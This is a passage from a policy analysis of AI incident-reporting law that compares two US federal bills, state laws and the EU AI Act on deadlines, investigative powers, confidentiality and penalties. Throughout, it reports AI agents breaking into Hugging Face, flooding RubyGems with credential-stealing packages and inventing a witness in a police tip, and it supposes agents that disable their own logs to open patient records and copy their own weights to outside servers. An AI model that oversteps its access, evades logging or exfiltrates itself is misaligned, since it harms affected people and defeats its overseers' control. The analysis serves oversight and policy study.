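A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company no reason to look for one. It may even encourage companies to look less carefully, since they can't miss the deadline for an incident they never notice. Companies do have other reasons to look, such as protecting their reputation and preventing a worse accident. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, but a less careful company might not.

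The deadline could run from when a company *should have* known about an incident. That would punish negligence, but it would also lead to arguments about what a reasonable company would have noticed, since nobody has agreed on how thoroughly developers should monitor their agents. Even a diligent search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first search missed the January 2026 break-in.

A monitoring duty would be clearer. Commerce could require developers to review the records of any agent with live internet access within, say, 14 days, using automated tools to flag suspicious ones. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had until 1 August to review the run that produced the police tip. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic took the more drastic step of switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch this kind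 of behaviour.

The FRONTIER Act would partly address this. A large frontier developer's published safety plan would have to cover "identifying and responding to" critical safety incidents, and the developer would have to follow it. If a developer committed in its plan to reviewing agents' records weekly and then skipped the reviews for two months, it would have broken the law, even if it then reported on time. But a developer could commit to very little in its plan, and Moran's bill has no similar requirement.

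### Asking questions

Moran's bill would let Commerce inspect and obtain records, put witnesses under oath, issue subpoenas, investigate inside and outside the United States and require corrective action. But it would have these powers "to enforce this section", and the records it demanded would have to be relevant to whether someone had complied.

In the police case, Commerce could therefore subpoena Anthropic's internal messages to find out whether an employee had noticed the tip in August, which would make the report late. It would be harder for Commerce to ask why the model invented a witness or why the monitoring took ten weeks to catch it. Commerce could do so indirectly, by checking whether the company had left a known safeguard failure out of its report, which must include any such failure. This works only if the company has investigated, because otherwise it doesn't know the cause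 and has omitted nothing.

The power to require "corrective action" is also limited, since it exists only to enforce the duty to report. The bill's example is "the production of omitted records or materials". If a Secretary tried to use the power to make a company retrain or withdraw a model, the company would have the better argument.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer, but would not give the office power to subpoena documents or witnesses about the incident. The office could still ask for information, and a company that wanted good relations with its regulator would usually provide it. If a very large frontier developer refused, Commerce could order an extra outside assessment. If a smaller developer refused, Commerce would have to write a regulation adding questions to the standard report, or hope that the Attorney General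 sued over a violation and obtained the documents in court.

Even without any power over the company, Commerce could use a prompt report to help other people protect themselves. In the example of the escaped copy, the business that owns the rented server can switch it off in minutes, but someone has to tell it about the copy. Moran's bill lets the Secretary coordinate with other agencies to "receive, analyze, and act upon reports", so the FBI or CISA could begin work the same day. This is the best argument for a short deadline, because the copy may have moved by the seventh day, even though a report would still be useful to an investigator then.

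### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning one that is present or impending. A narrower order could ban a single use of the model, or allow the company to keep using it only with a particular safeguard.

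An emergency order begins as a provisional one, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close for that. The rest of the procedure follows a tight schedule:

1. The company has ten days from receiving the order to ask for a hearing.
2. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
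3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the decision if that is earlier.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40 and leaves five days to issue the final order, which is possible only while a provisional order is in force. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the model would go back into use. Commerce could then do nothing under this part of the Act until the facts changed, because the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts.

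A company could challenge a provisional order in court immediately only on constitutional grounds. Once the order was final, the company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. These limits seem reasonable for a power that could shut down a company's main product, but 45 days without ordinary court review is a long time for a business if the Secretary is wrong.

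The orders would do little about most of the incidents developers would report, because few would come near the Act's threshold for catastrophic harm. The Secretary could have acted on the Hugging Face intrusion only by finding that the same agents were about to do something far worse. Commerce would need to know a great deal about the agents to make that finding, and the Act gives it no subpoena power to get the information.

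A report also doesn't automatically lead to an order. The Under Secretary must review it but doesn't have to pass it to the Secretary. Only the outside organisations that assess very large developers would have to alert the Secretary, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

Commerce has already stopped a frontier model without any of this. On 12 June 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive that effectively forced the company to deactivate Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Miami Herald reports.

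The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders with no hearing or time limit. It might not have prevented the June directive, though, because the rule would apply only when the government acts because of such a risk. An official who cited foreign access to sensitive technology instead could still try to use export law.

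### Nobody to find the cause

Neither bill creates an office to work out why an incident happened. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. It can subpoena evidence after a crash and publishes its findings and recommendations, but it doesn't regulate or punish airlines. Congress created it nearly 60 years ago.

The Department of Homeland Security tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order and without subpoena power. In 2024 the board published a detailed account of how intruders had got into Microsoft's Exchange email service, so the approach can work for digital incidents. But a department can close a body it has set up, and Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025 while the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telecommunications companies.

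An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB could have investigated the police tip further than Anthropic's own report does. It could have asked why the instructions prohibited making purchases but not submitting forms, and whether other developers were running agents on random web pages with the same omission. Anthropic can answer the first question but not the second, because its competitors have no obligation to help it. An investigator with subpoena power could compare several companies and publish one recommendation to all of them.

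The main objection is that AI incidents are harder to investigate than crashes. A model has no equivalent of a flight recorder to establish what it was "trying" to do, the few people who could interpret its records mostly work for the developers, and a full investigation might take longer than the model stays in use. These difficulties are reasons to investigate only a few incidents a year and to borrow staff from outside evaluators, but they don't seem to justify leaving all the analysis to the company that had the accident.

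Sen. Mark Warner's bill, the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to creating such a body. It would put an AI Risk Board inside NIST. The board would include members chosen by NIST, Commerce, CISA, NSA and the Treasury, as well as outside experts, some of them from AI companies. It would develop ways to evaluate which capabilities are dangerous and recommend best practices, for example on cybersecurity, but it wouldn't investigate incidents.

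Warner's bill deals with causes separately from the board. NIST would run a public database of AI incidents, built from voluntary submissions and public reports. For each incident it considered including, it would have to identify "causal factors", such as the AI system, how someone deployed it, or misuse. Neither House bill requires this much of Commerce. But NIST would have to rely on those sources, with no power to demand logs or interview engineers.

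A workable approach would give Commerce, or preferably a separate board, the subpoena power in Moran's bill and extend it to cover the causes of incidents as well as compliance. A separate board would help because engineers are more likely to speak freely to an investigator who can't penalise their employer.

### The office that would read the reports

The FRONTIER Act creates a new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints that person. The President appoints Commerce's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The new Under Secretary would need no Senate confirmation and would have no fixed term.

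The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, set up a licensing system for outside verification organisations, define which changes to a model or a safety plan count as significant, and open secure channels for incident reports and risk summaries. The bill authorises no money for this work, and the only fees it provides for would cover the cost of registering large developers. Moran's bill also authorises no money, and it creates no new office. By contrast, the June discussion draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the department's existing AI testing centre, along with special authority to hire technical experts at higher pay.

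That centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would be the obvious place to analyse incident reports, but neither bill mentions it, and it is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

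The story also raises doubts about who controls CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits with an earlier account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) said on 12 October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

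There is a case for the move. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, and some observers told the Associated Press that being close to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence and money. In an emergency, it would help if the people who understood the report could reach someone able to direct several agencies. The White House has also begun to build its own reporting process. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a way for developers to flag incidents. If Congress passed either bill without accounting for that process, companies might have to report the same incident to two parts of the government, each with its own forms and experts.

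Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. For incident reports, it matters just as much that officials could be hostile to the company reporting. The administration has put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military use of its models, according to the Miami Herald. A company in that position would have to send its most embarrassing information to officials who might report to the people it was fighting. The law could force it to file, but if it distrusted those officials, it would have good reason to write the shortest report that complied. The FRONTIER Act would make that easy because it requires only three items.

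Congress could reduce the problem by establishing the office in law, with its own budget and a Senate-confirmed head who serves a fixed term. It could also require the office to publish how many reports it received each quarter and how many it followed up. These measures would not guarantee independence, since a determined President can pressure almost any official, but they would help outsiders notice if reports stopped arriving or nobody was reading them.

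## Confidentiality, limits on use and penalties

A candid incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew and when. Moran's bill would stop most people from using a report against the company that filed it. The FRONTIER Act would restrict who could see a report but would not limit how they could use it.

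Developers already have some reason to worry. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Both companies had by then published detailed accounts of their incidents. The FTC might well have investigated without those accounts, but a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude it is safer to write less down.

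### What Moran's bill would protect

Suppose 300 hospitals use a company's AI agent to maintain their software. An engineer discovers that the agent can switch off its own activity log and has twice done so before opening patient records it had no permission to see. The company reports this to Commerce on time and attaches a memo in which its lawyer estimates what it might owe if patients sued.

The bill Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts records that another statute withholds. Statutes enacted since 2009 must cite that exemption explicitly for it to apply, and Moran's bill does. The bill would also block requests under state and local records laws, so a journalist couldn't get a report from a state agency that had received a copy.

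The company could give Commerce its lawyer's memo and still withhold it from the patients' lawyers as privileged. Under the bill, filing a report would not waive attorney-client privilege, trade secret protection or the protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation. Normally, at least in most federal courts, a company that shows a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone else.

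Nobody could use the report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company, or demand it in *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require documents from the other. The same protection covers material that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. The agent's logs and the engineers' messages existed for other reasons, so a patient could still demand them. That seems right, because a company shouldn't be able to make damaging evidence unusable by copying it into a federal form. But the protection gives the company a reason to put its most candid analysis in a document written only for Commerce, and to give its own engineers a less candid one.

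This protection applies only in cases against the developer that filed the report. It would not cover a supplier or an executive who ignored a warning. If Anthropic had reported its cybersecurity incidents under the bill, a victim suing the company that supplied the faulty exercises could have asked a court for Anthropic's report. Employees who know that a report might be used against them personally may tell the company's investigators less.

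Finally, no federal, state or local government could use the submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against," the developer. This is broader than the rule for court cases because it covers the information, not only the document. It could interfere with ordinary rulemaking. If five developers reported that their agents could disable their logs in the same way, Commerce might want to require every developer to store logs where agents can't reach them. Read literally, the bill would not let Commerce rely on the reports to impose that rule on the five developers that filed them.

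Congress doesn't have to offer companies these protections. The constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people, not corporations, so Congress could require a company to report and then let prosecutors use the report against it. Moran's bill forgoes that option to encourage fuller reports.

### The exceptions

The bill has three exceptions to its limits on use. Agencies may use reported information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty. And anyone remains liable for the underlying incident if information "obtained independently of the report" can prove that liability.

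In the hospital example, assuming that Commerce knows about the flaw only from the report, the exceptions would probably work like this:

| Action | Allowed under Moran's bill? |
|---|---|
| Commerce warns the 300 hospitals | Yes, because the warning reduces a risk to public safety |
| Commerce orders the company to fix the flaw | The limits on use probably don't prevent it, but Commerce needs authority from another law |
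| Commerce fines the company for reporting late | Yes |
| The FTC uses the report to bring a case for misleading the hospitals | Probably not |
| A patient sues using the hospital's own records | Yes |
| A patient sues using the report | No |

The order to fix the flaw is the hardest case. Ordering a company to change its product is regulation by any normal definition, so the general rule forbids Commerce to base the order on the report. The public-safety exception permits it if the flaw endangers the public and not just the company's reputation. But Commerce still needs a legal power to issue the order, and the bill's enforcement powers don't supply one. Export-control law, which the department used against two of Anthropic's models in June, would be poorly suited to requiring a repair to a log in an American hospital. Commerce might therefore only be able to ask the company to fix the flaw.

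The public-safety exception could also be too broad. The FTC could argue that fining one company prevents risks to the public by making others more careful. If a court agreed, the exception would permit almost every enforcement action that the general rule forbids, and companies would go back to writing guarded reports. Congress could avoid this by allowing agencies to use a report to issue warnings and require repairs, but not to impose penalties for the incident.

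"Independently" also needs a definition. Suppose the FTC reads the report and then subpoenas the agent's logs for the two days it mentions. The logs aren't part of the report, but the FTC knew which ones to request only because of it. When federal prosecutors force a witness to testify under a grant of immunity, they have to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. Moran's bill doesn't assign that burden to anyone. A strict reading would give a company near-immunity from government action for any incident it reported before officials heard about it elsewhere, while a loose one would let prosecutors use the report as a guide to the evidence. The fairest compromise may be to treat any record that existed before the company began its report as independent, whoever requests it, and to keep the company's later analysis out of court.

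### The FRONTIER Act's lighter protection

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House, requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports to staff with "a specific need to know" and to guard against unauthorised access. The Act does not preserve privilege, keep a report out of court or limit its use in enforcement. In the hospital example, the Justice Department could build a case on the report, and a patient who sued could demand the company's copy in discovery, so the company would have good reason to leave the lawyer's memo out of the report.

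The Act would give the outside organisations that assess very large developers immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers would get no comparable immunity for what they reported.

Public access is also less certain than under Moran's bill. The FRONTIER Act exempts the outside assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but that exemption doesn't extend to incident reports. Commerce could probably withhold much of an incident report under the general exemption for confidential business information, though it might have to defend each decision in court. (Even the exemption for assessments may be defective. It cites the Freedom of Information Act's section as a whole, not the specific paragraph that new statutes have had to cite since 2009.)

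State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries. If all 50 did, a description of an unrepaired weakness would be in 50 more offices, and the Act doesn't exempt those copies from state public records laws. The Act also leaves generally applicable state laws in force, so an attorney general could use a report to support a consumer protection lawsuit.

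There is still a good argument for involving the states. An attorney general who opted in could sue a developer that failed to report, even if the federal government had lost interest in doing so. But states opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, and the Act says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. If the Under Secretary never did, states might be unable to opt in.

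### The White House offer of November 2026

The administration has changed its tone on legal consequences. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

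By 12 November the task force was discussing how to get critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). These providers, which include banks, energy companies and emergency services, are more likely to be victims of an AI-powered attack than to have developed the model used in it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described a discussion, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. Emil Michael also told the meeting about progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents.

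*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post from the software company Emergent, reports more specifically that the task force urged agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, if they voluntarily report critical incidents. The post attributes this to an unnamed official and gives two different days for the meeting. The general change of direction is well supported, but the evidence for the 12-month offer to AI developers is much weaker.

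Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that on 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage companies to share cybersecurity information. The matter was urgent partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, was due to expire on 11 December. Constantin (2026) had linked the November discussion to that deadline in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

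Regulators' promises are weaker than Moran's clauses because they wouldn't bind patients or state attorneys general, and a later administration could abandon them. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reported an incident during a 12-month period of leniency could still be penalized for it in the fourth year. A careful company would want the protection in a statute, or at least a written commitment that covered its report permanently.

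### The price of a late report

Moran's bill would let Commerce impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million for a violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for failing to report is $1 million a day. If a company files its report 37 days after discovering an incident, the largest possible penalties are:

- **AI Incident Reporting Act:** the report was due by day 7, so it is 30 days late, and 30 × $2 million = $60 million.
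- **FRONTIER Act:** the report was due by day 3, so it is 34 days late, and 34 × $1 million = $34 million.

The FRONTIER Act would be the harsher of the two for the first few days because its deadline comes sooner. The maximum penalties are equal on day 11, at $8 million, and Moran's is higher after that. These figures apply only if a missing report counts as a continuing violation. A company could argue that it broke the law only once, when it missed the deadline, which would reduce the maximum to $2 million or $1 million. The argument is weak because the duty to file continues after the deadline.

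Commerce could impose Moran's penalty itself after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. It would have to consider the seriousness of the violation and the company's culpability, record and good-faith efforts to comply. Most companies would therefore pay less than the maximum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to impose a penalty. A federal lawsuit would take priority over a state one about the same violation.

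Under the FRONTIER Act, the civil penalty rises to $10 million a day if a company disobeys an emergency order, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Neither bill creates a criminal penalty for failing to report an incident.

A $60 million penalty is small for the largest companies. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's top revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, more than twice Moran's maximum daily penalty. The same penalty could bankrupt a start-up with no revenue. A maximum based on a percentage of revenue would suit large companies better, but it would need a minimum amount so that it also applied to start-ups.

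### When concealment would pay

Reporting an incident costs a company some amount *r* for certain. If the company conceals the incident, it comes out anyway with probability *p*, and the company then suffers the public damage *L* and pays a penalty *F*. Concealment is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × (*L* + *F*) is less than *r*.

Suppose that public knowledge of the incident would cost the company $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers. These are invented figures, and the penalties are the maximums:

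| Situation | Cost of reporting | Penalty if caught | Concealment pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report becomes public; caught on day 37 under the FRONTIER Act | $300 million | $34 million | 90% |
| Report becomes public; caught on day 37 under Moran's bill | $300 million | $60 million | 83% |
| The same, with Moran's penalty doubled | $300 million | $120 million | 71% |
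| Report becomes public; caught after a year under Moran's bill | $300 million | $716 million | 30% |
| Report stays confidential; caught on day 37 under Moran's bill | $50 million | $60 million | 14% |

Doubling the penalty does little to make the company report, because the company mostly fears the publicity. Keeping the report confidential does far more, since the company then avoids most of the damage by reporting. This is the best argument for Moran's limits on use. The daily penalty also becomes a serious deterrent if the company expects the incident to come out eventually, because the penalty keeps growing until then.

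The comparison leaves out some reasons to report. A cover-up usually does more damage than the original incident, executives may worry about their own liability, and a company that hides a flaw may suffer a worse accident later. But the chance of being caught can be very low. If an agent disables a log inside the company and five employees know, that chance might be 5%, and in every row of the table the company would then do better to conceal the incident.

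Both bills may also discourage a company that has missed the deadline from reporting at all. Filing late stops the penalty from growing but reveals to the government that the company owes one. Under Moran's bill, the discovery date in the report could prove that it was late. Commerce could count a voluntary late report as a good-faith effort to comply, but it would be better to publish in advance a low maximum penalty for companies that come forward before anyone asks.

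### Secrecy or publication

Confidentiality has benefits beyond encouraging reports. A report may describe a weakness that other companies haven't fixed, so publishing it could help attackers. It may also reveal how a company trains its models. A company that has to publish its first guess within days will probably guess as little as possible.

But other people need the information. Hoefer argues that incident records give evaluators real behaviour to test for and help standards bodies see which precautions work. Insurers could use them to judge which controls reduce risk, and courts could use them to tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. Moran's bill would prevent courts from using reports this way in cases against the reporting company. Evaluators, standards bodies and insurers would see a report only if Commerce or the company chose to share it.

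Secrecy also makes Commerce hard to supervise. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. It also says that current reporting regimes don't reliably ensure that anyone investigates an incident independently or that the rest of the industry learns from it. If a company filed a confidential report and Commerce ignored it, outsiders might never know about the incident or the neglect. A company could also use its filing as an excuse for silence, by telling customers that the matter was with the government. Under either bill, the company could publish its own account but wouldn't have to.

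Neither bill clearly lets Commerce send technical lessons from incident reports to other developers. Moran's bill permits sharing with other agencies and lets officials use reports to prevent risks, which could include warning a competitor. But federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, so a cautious official might not give that warning.

The two sides mostly want different documents, the first report and a later public summary. The first report should stay confidential because its main purpose is to help officials respond. Once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a fixed period such as 90 days, Commerce could publish a technical summary of what failed and what fixed it, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker. The summary should name the company if the incident is already public. Companies would lose some of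 the benefit of confidentiality once the summary is out, so Congress should keep the limits on using the original report in court even after that.

### Protecting employees who speak up

The penalties in both bills depend on someone finding out about an unreported incident, and that person will often be an employee. Yet neither bill forbids a company to fire, demote or sue an employee who tells Commerce. Employees could at least use the FRONTIER Act's public reporting channel, but Moran's bill doesn't include one.

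Existing law partly protects employees who disclose incidents. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Today an engineer who reveals a dangerous incident may not be able to point to any violation. Either bill would change that, because the company's failure to report would be illegal. But the immunity covers only claims over trade secrets and wouldn't stop the company from firing the engineer. Federal law also protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, but an incident such as an AI agent disabling a log doesn't fit that category well.

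Better protection from retaliation could change the company's calculation considerably. If each of the five employees who know about the disabled log has a 1% chance of telling Commerce, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will tell is about 5%. If better protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the total rises to about 23%. That is above the 14% threshold at which reporting becomes cheaper in the table's confidential case. Moran's limits on use wouldn't apply to the employee's information, because it would not come from the company's report.

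Congress should ban retaliation, let employees sue over it, and void any confidentiality agreement that prevents them from contacting Commerce. It could also pay employees who report incidents. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, which would be $6 million to $18 million on a $60 million penalty. With a daily penalty, however, that formula would give employees a reason to wait, because each day of delay could add up to $600,000 to the reward while the dangerous model kept running. A fixed payment would avoid this problem.

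## Reporting duties in US states and the European Union

California's SB 53 is the only US law in force in December 2026 that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. It would not require them to report an agent that escaped from a test and hurt nobody. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's reporting requirement has applied since August 2025 and may cover more incidents, but it depends on a definition written for a different kind of product.

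### Three closely related state laws

California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident presents an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

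SB 53's four reporting triggers closely resemble the FRONTIER Act's, with one large difference. A loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and the same condition applies to stolen weights. If a foreign government stole a complete copy of a model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it killed or injured someone, and by then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the theft.

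The deception trigger requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", but not an injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with proposed amendments to SB 53, calls assessing this risk a judgement that "a developer cannot make with confidence."

A report under California's SB 53 has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

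New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The report has the same four items as California's, and the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

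New York requires every frontier developer to report, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. California's law also covers every frontier developer and penalizes only large ones, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that had spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would break both laws by failing to report an incident, but neither law sets a penalty for such a company. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to developers of any size.

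Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the other two laws. Developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires outside audits starting in 2028.

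### Europe's borrowed definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations would fall just below the American threshold but well above the European one.

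The definition of a serious incident is much less generous. The Act's drafters wrote it for AI *systems*, meaning products built around a model for some use, and they didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
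- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

"Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so an agent that copied a company's private data might not have caused a serious incident.

The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which interpret serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own weights to an outside system. The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, uses the same interpretation. It also sets deadlines for reporting, which the Act requires "without undue delay": two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission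 enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

OpenAI signed the Code, and it reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. The Act covers models that a company has put on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model that did most of the damage. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI happened to release that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

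OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby code, with hundreds of software packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI suspects that uncertainty about the definition at least partly explains this, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside.

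The EU has the largest fines, at up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. EU officials can share some of the information they receive with US officials. A European office was legally entitled to a report on the Hugging Face attack and might pass information from it to the US government, but no US federal agency was entitled to a report itself.

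### The duties side by side

| Regime | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) | Four triggers; stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt | 15 days; 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement if imminent | Exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
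| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers file with officials and don't have to publish | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Developers file with officials and don't have to publish | $3 million per violation | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
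| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Four kinds of serious harm; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes, since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
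| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Developers that Commerce designates | Seven categories, including failed attempts, capabilities and some near misses | 7 days at most | Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from federal and state records requests | $2 million a day | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) | Four triggers, of which one requires harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if the risk is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Anonymised yearly figures | $1 million a day | No |

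The Illinois penalty comes from *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, which the local radio station Rewind 93.5 published shortly before the governor signed the bill. The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

No authority has published a count of the reports it has received. California must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until then, the public will learn little from the state. Officials can share individual reports with legislators and the governor, but those copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret, CalMatters (2025) reported.

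California's first summary could well show no incidents. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definitions, so a count of zero would reflect the definitions more than the safety of the models. The summary would be more useful if it also listed how many of the reports California received turned out not to qualify.

### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer is testing how well an unreleased frontier model repairs software. The model finds an unguarded connection to the internet, uses it to read some public documentation, and returns to the task. It attacks nothing and doesn't hide what it did. Engineers find the episode in its log at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

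In a worse version of the same event, the agent also copies its own weights to a rented server, but the engineers delete the copy before anyone uses it.

Suppose both federal bills have become law, Commerce has designated the model, and the developer has signed the EU's Code and sells other models in Europe.

| Regime | The agent only reaches the internet | The agent also copies out its weights |
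|---|---|---|
| California | No report | No report |
| New York | Probably no report | Probably no report |
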